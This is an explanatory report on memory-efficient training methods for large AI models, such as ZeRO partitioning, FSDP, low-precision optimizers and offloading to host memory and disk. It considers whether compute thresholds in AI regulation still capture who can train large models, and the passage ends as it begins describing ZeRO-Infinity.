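# Memory-efficient training of large AI models: who can train them, and whether compute thresholds still work

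## What it takes to train a large model, and what compute thresholds measure

Memory-efficient training is a group of methods for training large artificial intelligence (AI) models on hardware that could not otherwise hold them. One method, partitioned data parallelism, splits the information a training run must keep in memory across many processors. Another, offloading, moves some of this information from the processor's memory to the computer's main memory or disks. Engineers adopted both methods as models became too large for the memory of a single chip.

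The methods also matter for policy. A European Union law places duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train, as a United States executive order did for a time. One reason for these thresholds was that only well-funded organisations were likely to exceed them. That reason may be weaker if developers can now train large models on less hardware. Judging this requires knowing what happens in training, what must be held in memory, and what the thresholds measure.

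### One training step

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters. A processor runs a batch of text through the network, compares the network's predictions with the actual text, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Ultra-Scale Playbook's *First Steps*, a chapter of an online guide to large-scale training, divides each round into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step.

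In the forward pass, the processor carries the batch through the layers in order, multiplying by each layer's parameters, to produce predictions. During training, memory must hold both the parameters and the activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer. Determined AI's *Activation Memory* explains that activations accumulate during the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. A finished model in ordinary use doesn't need to keep them.

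The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse. For each parameter, the processor computes a gradient, a number that gives how fast and in which direction the error changes when that parameter changes. The gradients for a layer depend on the activations that went into it, so the processor reads the stored activations and can free those for each layer once it has finished with that layer. Meanwhile, the gradients accumulate in memory, one for each parameter.

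Finally, a rule called the optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of each gradient and needs no other numbers. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, stores two more numbers per parameter: a running average of past gradients and a running measure of their variance. These numbers are part of the optimizer states. The processor must keep them and the parameters from one step to the next, but it can discard the activations and gradients.

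*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up the memory each parameter needs during mixed-precision training, in which the processor does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keeps 32-bit copies where accuracy matters. Each parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimizer states take 12: a 32-bit copy of the parameter and Adam's two numbers, at 4 bytes each. The parameters, gradients and optimizer states, which engineers together call the model states, therefore take 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fits in 3 GB once trained but needs at least 24 GB for its model states during training.

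Activations take up additional memory, and the amount is harder to specify because it grows with the size of the batch and the length of the texts. For the same GPT-2, with a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at about 60 GB. Engineers can reduce this to about 8 GB by saving only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which adds about a third more computation. Recomputation is hard to avoid at larger scale. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, a 64-layer network with four million tokens in a batch would have to save roughly 84 TB of activations if it recomputed nothing.

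### Three tiers of memory

Most large-scale training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips, which engineers call accelerators. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The server also has host memory, which is the ordinary memory of its central processor (CPU), and NVMe storage (fast solid-state disks).

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server, has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, or 2.3 TB in total. It comes with 2 TB of host memory, expandable to 4 TB, and eight 3.84 TB NVMe drives add about 31 TB. At 16 bytes per parameter, one of these GPUs could hold the model states of a model with 18 billion parameters if nothing else took up room. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, would need about 6.5 TB for its model states, more than the server's GPU and host memory combined, even with the 4 TB option.

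Memory speeds differ far more than capacities. Each GPU of the B300's generation can read its own memory at up to about 8 TB per second, based on NVIDIA's total for a 72-GPU system. NVIDIA specifies 19.2 TB per second for the newer Rubin GPU, which has the same 288 GB capacity. Host memory is much slower, at about a sixteenth of that speed for the CPU that accompanies Rubin. This CPU has up to 1.5 TB of memory and reaches 1.2 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

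The speed of the connection between host memory and the GPU also matters. In the Rubin system it carries 1.8 TB per second, which Tom's Hardware says is seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6, the latest version of the standard connection in ordinary servers. A server that uses PCIe Gen 6 can therefore move only about 0.25 TB per second between host memory and the GPU. NVMe storage is slower still. Any method that keeps model states outside the accelerator has to work around these differences in speed.

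### Dividing the work among processors

Developers of large models use many accelerators at once, and they have several ways to share out the work.

In basic data parallelism, every processor holds a full copy of the model states and handles a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the processors average their gradients so every copy makes the same update. Adding processors speeds up training but does not reduce the memory each one needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the method ran out of memory on 32 GB GPUs for models above 1.4 billion parameters.

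Model parallelism splits each layer across processors. Each processor holds a slice of the layer's parameters and does the matching slice of the arithmetic. This solves the memory problem, but the processors must exchange results at every layer, which requires very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers several years ago, each GPU achieved less than 5% of its peak speed. Manufacturers have since extended fast links from a single server to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but model parallelism still depends on them.

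Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a run of consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. The later processors would stand idle while the first ones worked, so engineers split the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. Some processors still stand idle at the start and end of each batch. Engineers can keep this idle time to a small share of the total by using a larger batch, but that requires more memory for activations and can make the model learn less from each token.

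Developers can combine these methods. Partitioned data parallelism, of which ZeRO is an early form, splits the batch as basic data parallelism does but does not keep a full copy of the model on each device.

### Counting operations

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, not on memory. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU with a peak rate of 312 trillion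 FLOP/s. Running at that rate for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

How To Scale Your Model derives a simple rule for the total number of operations in a training run by counting those in matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work. Suppose a layer receives *n* tokens, each represented by a row of *a* numbers, and multiplies them by a parameter matrix with *a* rows and *b* columns. Each number in the output takes *a* multiplications and about as many additions. The output has *n* × *b* numbers, so the forward pass through the layer takes about 2*nab* operations.

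The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. One yields the gradients for the parameters. The other yields the gradients for the layer's inputs, without which the calculation could not continue to the layer before. Each costs another 2nab, and the sum is 6nab. Since *ab* is the number of parameters in the matrix and n the number of tokens, adding up over all the layers and all the training text gives:

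training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the small examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission calculates its training compute as 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text and needs more compute as the text gets longer. This omission is usually harmless. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention dominates a typical large model's compute only when texts exceed roughly 64,000 tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives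 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for a given token. All the experts must still be held somewhere in memory, so these models can require a lot of memory but comparatively little compute.

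The total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by their running time, their peak rate in FLOP/s, and the fraction of that rate they achieve. Erben and colleagues put this fraction at 20% to 60% for typical language-model training. The Commission applies the method to an image-generating model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. Assuming the GPUs achieved 50% of a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s, it arrives at about 10^23 FLOP.

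Memory appears in neither formula. Splitting or moving the model states does not change the number of parameters or tokens. Recomputing activations does add operations, but the Commission lets developers leave these out of the count. Under the second formula, a tenth of the processors running ten times as long at the same efficiency reach the same total.

### Why laws refer to compute

Some laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Other rules and proposals set thresholds for hardware. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, included a reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second, whatever their owners used them for.

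The case for counting operations is that training compute tracks capability to some degree and that a regulator can use it early. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want it used only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. Compute can be estimated before there is a model to test, because developers plan the number of parameters and tokens in advance. A developer who knows that a planned run will cross the threshold can take precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft.

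Compute thresholds were also attractive because training a model large enough to reach them is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. These estimates assume a rental price of $1.80 per hour for an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which Heim and Koessler describe as rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at that level excludes most university groups and small companies without exempting them by name. It becomes less effective at excluding them over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys from machine-learning GPUs doubles about every two years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite.

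Memory-efficient training might make compute thresholds outdated sooner. Rajbhandari and colleagues presented ZeRO partly as a "democratization" of large-model training, and if they are right, legislators' assumptions about who can train large models may already be out of date. If training needs less hardware, can more actors train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time? And do thresholds based on operations or hardware still cover the models and machines that regulators meant them to cover? Much depends on what "less hardware" means. A machine may have too little memory to hold a model or be too slow to finish training it, and fixing one problem may not help with the other.

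## Splitting the training state across processors

In basic data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model states, so 64 GPUs hold 64 identical copies. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) removes this duplication by splitting the model states across the GPUs. Most of the saving comes from the optimizer states, which take up three quarters of the model states' memory.

### Where the 16 bytes come from

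Of the 16 bytes per parameter in mixed-precision training with Adam, 12 go to the optimizer states. Eight of those 12 bytes follow from Adam's update rule, which He, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, set out. For a parameter with gradient *g*, Adam first updates two stored numbers:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *m* is a running average of past gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. Leaving aside a correction that matters mostly at the start of training, Adam then subtracts η × m / (√v + ε) from the parameter, where η sets the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each new *m* and *v* depends on the previous one, so a processor has to keep both, at 4 bytes each.

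The remaining 4 bytes hold a 32-bit copy of the parameter, called the master weight. Sixteen bits are enough for the forward and backward passes but too coarse for adding up many small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1 plus 0.001 equals 1, because the next number above 1 is about 1.008. A parameter stored only in this format could stop changing no matter how many small updates it received. The optimizer therefore updates the 32-bit copy and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

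GPT-2's model states take 24 GB. Adam's two running averages together take 12 GB, the master weights take 6 GB, and the 16-bit parameters and the gradients take 3 GB each.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is partly a convention. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also gives 16 bytes, but counts four 32-bit numbers (parameter, gradient and two averages) and no separate 16-bit copy. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, gives "up to" 16 bytes and notes that the amount depends on the number formats and the software. Real runs also need memory that this count leaves out. Software often gathers all the gradients into one temporary buffer before sending them, which can take another 6 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over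 30% of the memory still free.

### Recomputing activations

In activation checkpointing, the processor saves activations at only a few points in the network, called checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a stretch between two checkpoints, the processor recomputes the missing activations by running the forward pass through that stretch again.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and the processor saves a checkpoint every ten. It holds ten checkpoints plus the activations of the ten layers it is working on, or about 20 layers' worth instead of 100. In general, with checkpoints spaced this way, the memory needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. The second forward pass adds a third to the computation, raising it from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token.

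Large models still need a lot of memory for activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate about 60 GB for a 100-billion-parameter model with a batch of 32 texts. Splitting the model states does not reduce this, since each processor still keeps the activations for its own part of the batch. In runs that also use model parallelism, every GPU in a group would otherwise store the same activation checkpoints. The researchers calculate that dividing these among 16 GPUs could cut the checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model from about 33 GB per GPU to about 2 GB.

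### The three stages of ZeRO

ZeRO works because a processor needs optimizer states only for the parameters it updates, and a layer's parameters only while it is computing that layer. The method has three stages, each splitting one more part of the model states. In the formulas below, Ψ is the number of parameters and N is the number of processors.

Stage 1 splits the optimizer states. Each processor keeps all the parameters and gradients, which take 4Ψ bytes, but only 1/N of the optimizer states, for a total of 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N bytes. It runs the forward and backward passes on its part of the batch, as in basic data parallelism. The processors then combine their gradients. Each one updates the 1/N of the parameters for which it holds the optimizer states and sends the new values, but not the optimizer states, to all the others.

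Stage 2 also splits the gradients. As the backward pass produces the gradients for a group of parameters, every processor sends its version to the one that updates that group. That processor averages the versions, and the others delete theirs immediately instead of holding them until the pass ends. The memory per processor falls to 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N bytes.

In stage 3, no processor permanently holds the whole model. To compute a layer, a processor fetches the parts that the others store, then discards them after use. It does this in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. The gradients go to the responsible processors, as in stage 2. Each processor updates its own share of the parameters, and the others fetch the new values during the next forward pass. Each processor needs 16Ψ/N bytes to store its share of the training state.

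Rajbhandari and colleagues illustrate the savings with a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. Its parameters take 15 GB, its gradients 15 GB and its optimizer states 90 GB. At stage 1, each GPU holds 15 + 15 + 90/64 GB, or 31.4 GB.

| Method | Held in full by each GPU | Split among the GPUs | Bytes per GPU | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data parallelism | Parameters, gradients, optimizer states | Nothing | 16Ψ | 120 GB |
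| ZeRO stage 1 | Parameters, gradients | Optimizer states | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | Parameters | Gradients, optimizer states | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | Nothing | Parameters, gradients, optimizer states | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB |

At stages 1 and 2, adding processors eventually stops reducing the memory each one needs, because each still holds at least the full set of parameters. Even on 1,024 GPUs, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 TB per GPU at stage 2. Stage 3 removes this limit by splitting the parameters too, and the same model would need 15.6 GB per GPU.

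The cluster still has to hold one complete copy of the model states. In the example above, basic data parallelism takes 64 × 120 GB, or about 7.7 TB, while stage 3 takes 120 GB in total. Someone with a single GPU gains nothing from ZeRO's partitioning, since there are no duplicates to remove. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues point out that splitting the model states is standard practice in well-resourced organisations but requires several accelerators, which many practitioners lack.

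Stage 3 resembles model parallelism in that each GPU stores a slice of every layer. But in model parallelism each GPU also computes only its slice, and the GPUs exchange activations. At stage 3 each GPU computes the whole layer for its own texts, and the GPUs exchange parameters. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain in *PyTorch FSDP* why this difference affects speed. A GPU can't start on a layer until the activations from the previous one arrive, so exchanging them delays the computation. Parameters don't depend on the previous layer's results, so a GPU can fetch the next layer's parameters while it is still computing the current layer.

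### What the processors have to exchange

In basic data parallelism, the processors average their gradients through an operation called all-reduce, which has two halves. In the first, reduce-scatter, each of the N processors receives the others' gradients for 1/N of the parameters and adds them up. In the second, all-gather, the processors share these sums until each has all of them. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each processor moves (N − 1)/N times the size of the data in each half. With many processors, that is about Ψ numbers per half, or 2Ψ per training step.

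In stages 1 and 2, the reduce-scatter gives each processor the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, which is all it needs to update them. The processors then use the all-gather to distribute the updated parameters instead of the gradients. The traffic is still 2Ψ, even though stage 2 cuts the memory for model states by up to a factor of eight.

At stage 3, the processors gather the parameters once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. Total communication is 3Ψ, 50% more than in basic data parallelism. A separate all-gather after the update is no longer necessary, because the processors gather the updated parameters in the next forward pass. The extra Ψ comes entirely from discarding the parameters after the forward pass and fetching them again for the backward pass.

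A developer with spare memory can avoid the second fetch by keeping the parameters until the backward pass ends. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes an open project to build Portuguese language models, reports doing this for a 3.7-billion-parameter model. The project split the model states but kept the parameters in place between the forward and backward passes, which it treats as equivalent to stage 2. For its smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, it used basic data parallelism.

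### What the first experiments showed

Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft tested ZeRO in 2019 and 2020 on 400 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in 25 servers. They implemented stages 1 and 2 but not stage 3.

The researchers' largest model had 170 billion parameters, and they ran it by combining ZeRO with model parallelism. On models of 8 to 100 billion parameters, the cluster averaged 15 quadrillion FLOP/s, a little over 30% of its peak. Their system was up to ten times as fast as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for model parallelism. Much of the difference came from the network. Megatron-LM had to split the layers of the larger models across several servers, and links between servers carried only 12.5 GB per second, compared with 300 GB per second inside a server. ZeRO let the researchers keep the model parallelism within one server.

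The researchers based their claim about democratization on a different test, in which they trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on 128 GPUs without model parallelism. Basic data parallelism could not go beyond 1.4 billion. Users did not have to rewrite their models, as model parallelism often requires, so teams needed less engineering skill. But 128 of the leading GPUs of the time was still a large amount of hardware.

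They also found that a 60-billion-parameter model trained more than twice as fast when they doubled the number of GPUs. Each GPU then stored a smaller share of the model states and had room for a larger part of the batch, which made its arithmetic more efficient.

Most of these results are measurements of speed, not completed training runs. The researchers report training one model from start to finish, Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps. By their account, it was the largest language model in the world as of May 2020.

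The best-known figure, a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, was a projection. The model states would take 16 TB, and stage 3 would divide them into shares of about 16 GB, which fit on a 32 GB GPU. The same researchers expected the training to take over a year. Training BERT-Large, which has 330 million parameters, had taken 67 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much computation per text, so training it on the same data would take 140 days, and a larger model would probably need more data and longer texts.

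### PyTorch's version and later tests

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, has its own form of partitioned data parallelism, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). Meta's engineers released it in early 2021 in a separate library, FairScale, and then built a version into PyTorch.

FSDP divides a model into units of one or more layers. At full sharding, which corresponds to ZeRO stage 3, each GPU assembles one unit at a time, so its memory must hold its own share of the model states plus the largest assembled unit. For example, if 64 GPUs train a 70-billion-parameter model in 80 equal units, each GPU's share is 17.5 GB. The full parameters and gradients of one unit add about 3.5 GB, and fetching the next unit early adds somewhat more.

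The benchmarks that PyTorch published when it introduced FSDP partly tested the trillion-parameter projection. The engineers used 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 40 GB each, and a 400 Gbit/s network connection for each server of eight GPUs. Training reached 51% of the GPUs' peak rate with a 175-billion-parameter model and 27% with a trillion-parameter model. The GPUs had about 5 TB of memory in total, while mixed-precision Adam would have needed 16 TB for the larger model, so the engineers used a simpler optimizer that stores less and moved parameters to host memory when the GPUs were not using them. They also fed the models random data, so the benchmarks showed that the system could execute training steps at this size but did not produce a trained model.

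Zhao and colleagues later tested FSDP on up to 512 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. FSDP matched the speed of basic data parallelism on small models. On large models, total speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

The current version, FSDP2, stores its share of each parameter separately. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiencies in GPU training, explains that the first version sometimes reserved memory for a new layer before releasing the old one, so memory use jumped unpredictably. FSDP2 solves this but has to copy data before and after each exchange. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these copies took 6.4% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 tokens per GPU in each step. The paper nevertheless calls FSDP2 the "workhorse" for training on hundreds to thousands of GPUs. The method also works on chips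 not made by NVIDIA. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes fully sharded training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on Huawei's Ascend processors.

### Combining partitioning with other methods

Full sharding becomes less efficient as a cluster grows, because every exchange involves every GPU. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes PyTorch's system for training language models, reports that FSDP alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs. For larger clusters, it recommends adding model parallelism inside each server, usually across at most eight GPUs, and then pipeline parallelism beyond roughly 4,000 GPUs.

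Another remedy is hybrid sharding. The developer divides the cluster into groups, and each group holds one complete copy of the model states, split among its members. GPUs fetch parameters only from within their group, and the groups exchange only gradients. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), when the developers expanded FSDP2 from 16 to 60 servers, their measure of training speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. It recovered to 5,400 after they divided the 60 servers into six groups of ten. In exchange, each GPU had to hold six times as much of the model states as under full sharding.

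Partitioning can also reduce how much model parallelism a run needs. In the *veScale* (2025) comparison, systems with ZeRO stage 3 needed to split each layer across only four GPUs and still had room for a larger batch. This helped them outperform Megatron-LM, which lacked stage 3.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later phases of training, advises smaller projects to shard only when the run no longer fits on one GPU, and then only as much as necessary. It suggests full sharding for a single server with eight GPUs, where the internal links are fast enough to handle the extra traffic.

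### Getting below 16 bytes

Developers can also shrink the model states, for example by storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits each instead of 32. The averages then take about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 8, which reduces the total from 16 bytes to about 10. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so the software divides the numbers into blocks and stores a separate scale for each block. The original 8-bit version of Adam uses blocks of 2,048 numbers, according to *Gefen* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer.

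Training can also do without the 32-bit master weights. *M+Adam* (2026), a study of low-precision training, counts 8 bytes per parameter for a version of Adam in which the parameter, the gradient and both averages are 16-bit numbers. To keep small updates from disappearing, this version rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only one running average per parameter. *Motif 3* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, used it as the main optimizer. If the average is a 32-bit number and everything else stays the same, the total is 12 bytes per parameter. Muon is harder to combine with partitioning because it needs a whole matrix of parameters to calculate an update, so GPUs that each hold a slice of the matrix must first gather the slices. *Motif 3* avoided this for the experts by storing each expert's matrices whole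 on one GPU.

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues combined several savings to reduce the total to 7 bytes per parameter. They replaced the 16-bit parameter and its 32-bit master copy with a 16-bit parameter and an 8-bit correction, which the software can combine into a 24-bit number. They used 16-bit gradients and stored the optimizer's two averages in 8 bits each. Simply rounding the averages to 8 bits made training fail, so they first applied a formula that spreads the values more evenly over the 256 available levels. The total falls to 5 bytes if the optimizer updates each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready and then deletes the gradient, but this doesn't work when a developer adds up gradients over several small batches before each update.

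Tests on standard language and vision tasks showed no measurable loss of quality. They included fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on Llama 3.1 8B, where peak memory fell from 175 to 113 GiB. That reduction is proportionally smaller than the change from 16 to 7 bytes because activations and other data also took up memory. An 8-billion-parameter model is also well below frontier scale, where small numerical errors can build up over more training steps.

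| Optimizer and number formats | Bytes per parameter | Model states for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard mixed precision | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Muon, 32-bit average | 12 | 840 GB |
| Adam, 8-bit averages | 10 | 700 GB |
| Adam, all 16-bit with random rounding | 8 | 560 GB |
| FlashOptim's version of Adam | 7 | 490 GB |
| FlashOptim, deleting gradients early | 5 | 350 GB |

These savings multiply with those from partitioning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that fully sharding a 70-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs, at 16 bytes per parameter, puts 140 GB on each GPU. At 7 bytes per parameter, each GPU would hold about 61 GB. The model states would then fit in a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, leaving less than 20 GB on each for activations and everything else.

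### Why the links must be fast

Shrinking the optimizer states does not reduce traffic between processors, because each state stays on the processor that stores it. At stage 3, processors exchange the parameters twice and the gradients once in each training step. For a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit formats, each transfer is 140 GB, so every GPU receives about 420 GB per step. Some developers send gradients as 32-bit numbers for accuracy, which raises the total to 560 GB.

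Over a 400 Gbit/s connection, which carries 50 GB per second, 420 GB takes 8.4 seconds. GPUs in the same server can shorten this if each receives a different part of the data and passes it on over the server's internal links. Over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection, the same transfer takes about 9.3 hours. At that rate, Turing-NLG's 300,000 training steps would take over 300 years.

Whether 8 seconds is a problem depends on how long the GPUs spend computing. Measurements by Wang and colleagues imply that a full step took about 5 seconds on their 64 GPUs, with about 8,000 tokens per GPU. A developer can lengthen the computation without adding traffic by giving each GPU more tokens, but only within limits. To fill nine hours with computation, each of those GPUs would have to process over 50 million tokens per step, for a total batch of more than 3 billion. Very large batches slow learning, and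 the example of a large run in the previous section used a batch of about 4 million tokens.

Slow networks can limit training speed even on supercomputers. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) studies Frontier, a US government machine with AMD GPUs whose servers have half the network bandwidth of a typical NVIDIA A100 server. The researchers first tried ZeRO++, a variant of stage 3 that compresses what it sends and keeps an extra copy of the parameters inside each server for the backward pass. This cut traffic between servers to a quarter and raised speed per GPU by up to 40.5%. They then arranged the shares to suit Frontier's layout, keeping most exchanges between neighbouring processors, and gained up to another 71%.

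The extra copies in ZeRO++ take memory, which on two of Frontier's servers reduced the largest model whose model states would fit from about 68 billion parameters to 55 billion. Even with compression, a home or office connection is far too slow. Sending a quarter of 420 GB at 100 Mbit/s would still take more than two hours per step, so developers who want to train over such connections use low-communication training, in which groups of processors exchange updates only rarely.

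## Moving the training state to ordinary memory and disk

Partitioning spreads one copy of the model states over several GPUs, so a developer still needs enough GPUs to hold that copy. For a 70-billion-parameter model, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the copy takes up 1.1 TB and requires four of NVIDIA's 288 GB GPUs before counting activations. Offloading removes this requirement by keeping some or all of the model states in host memory or on NVMe storage until a calculation needs them.

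Host memory and disks are cheaper than GPU memory as well as larger. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a recent offloading system, estimates that a gigabyte costs about $20 as GPU memory, $5 to $12 as host memory and $0.10 as NVMe storage. But the links from the GPU to host memory and disks are slow, so a GPU that fetched each number only when it needed it would spend most of its time waiting. Offloading systems differ mainly in what they move, when they move it, and which calculations they leave to the CPU.

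### Giving the update to the CPU

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides each training step between the GPU and the CPU. The GPU keeps the 16-bit parameters and runs the forward and backward passes. Host memory holds the gradients and the optimizer states, and the CPU calculates the parameter update.

The work is split this way because CPUs do arithmetic far more slowly than GPUs, so the CPU should get only work that stays small as the batch grows. In the forward and backward passes, every token goes through every layer, so the work is proportional to the model size, M, times the batch size, B, written O(MB). The optimizer changes each parameter once per step, however much text the batch contains, so its work is only O(M). With 8,000 tokens in a batch, the two passes take about 48,000 operations per parameter, while the Adam optimizer takes about a dozen.

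Ren and colleagues also looked for the split that moves the least data. A training step forms a loop in which the forward and backward passes use the parameters to produce gradients, and the update uses the gradients to produce new parameters. Splitting this loop between two processors cuts it in at least two places, because data must both leave the GPU and return to it. The smallest items that can cross are 16-bit numbers, at 2 bytes per parameter each way, so the minimum traffic is 4 bytes per parameter per step.

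Only a few arrangements reach this minimum. The master weights and Adam's two averages have to stay with the processor that calculates the update, or 32-bit numbers would cross the link and raise the traffic to at least 6 bytes. The 16-bit parameters have to stay on the GPU because the forward and backward passes both read them. The developer can therefore choose only where to put the gradients and the update. If the update moves to the CPU, along with the master weights and averages, the GPU stores 4 bytes per parameter instead of 16. If the gradients move too, it stores 2 bytes. Ren and colleagues conclude that no other arrangement saves more GPU memory without more traffic or heavier work for the CPU. Their proof assumes that each kind of data moves as a whole, and it covers only the model states, not activations.

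The GPU sends gradients to host memory in small groups while the backward pass is still running, so a large part of this transfer adds no time. When the pass ends, the CPU updates the master weights and the averages, then copies the new parameters back to the GPU in 16-bit form. For a 10-billion-parameter model, each step moves 20 GB in each direction.

The CPU does little of the work but can still delay training. PyTorch's standard CPU version of Adam took 14.8 seconds to update 10 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues wrote a version that made better use of the CPU's parallel instructions and took 2.6 seconds, compared with 1 second on a GPU. When the batch is small, even 2.6 seconds can exceed the time the GPU spends computing.

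For these cases, ZeRO-Offload has an option that lets the GPU start the next step before the CPU has finished the update. The GPU then works with parameters that are one update out of date. This made training 1.12 to 1.59 times as fast with a batch of eight texts. Using older parameters changes the mathematics of training, so the developers compared the results with ordinary training. On GPT-2, the error fell slightly more slowly at first but matched after about 5,000 of the 100,000 steps. On BERT-large, a 336-million-parameter model fine-tuned to answer questions, the final score was the same. Without the option, ZeRO-Offload does the same arithmetic as ordinary training, and its error curve on GPT-2 matched that of ordinary training.

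### What ZeRO-Offload achieved in 2021

Ren and colleagues ran a 13-billion-parameter model on one V100 GPU with 32 GB of memory. PyTorch alone ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. The new limit is 13 billion because the design keeps the model's 16-bit parameters on the GPU, where they take 26 GB and leave little room for anything else.

Training did not slow down. With a 10-billion-parameter model, the GPU achieved 40 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of its peak, compared with 30 trillion for PyTorch on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The GPU processed each batch of 512 texts in small groups and added up the gradients before each update, so the time the update took was spread over a lot of computation.

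A rival system, L2L, could fit an even larger model, of 17 billion parameters, on the same GPU by keeping only one block of layers there at a time. But it moved 28 bytes per parameter per step, compared with 4 for ZeRO-Offload, which was 14% faster on average.

ZeRO-Offload also works with several GPUs. It follows stage 2 of ZeRO, so each GPU sends only its own share of the gradients to host memory, and the total traffic stays the same as the number of GPUs grows. But each GPU still holds all the parameters. A server with 16 V100s was therefore limited to models of 13 billion parameters, or 70 billion with model parallelism. With 64 or more GPUs, ZeRO stage 2 without offloading was faster on a 10-billion-parameter model, because the GPUs had enough memory to train without the transfers.

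### Moving the parameters as well

With *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021), the parameters no longer all have to fit in GPU memory. It builds on stage 3 of ZeRO, in which no GPU permanently holds the whole model. Each GPU's share of the model states can stay on the GPU or move to host memory or NVMe storage. Activation checkpoints can also move to host memory.

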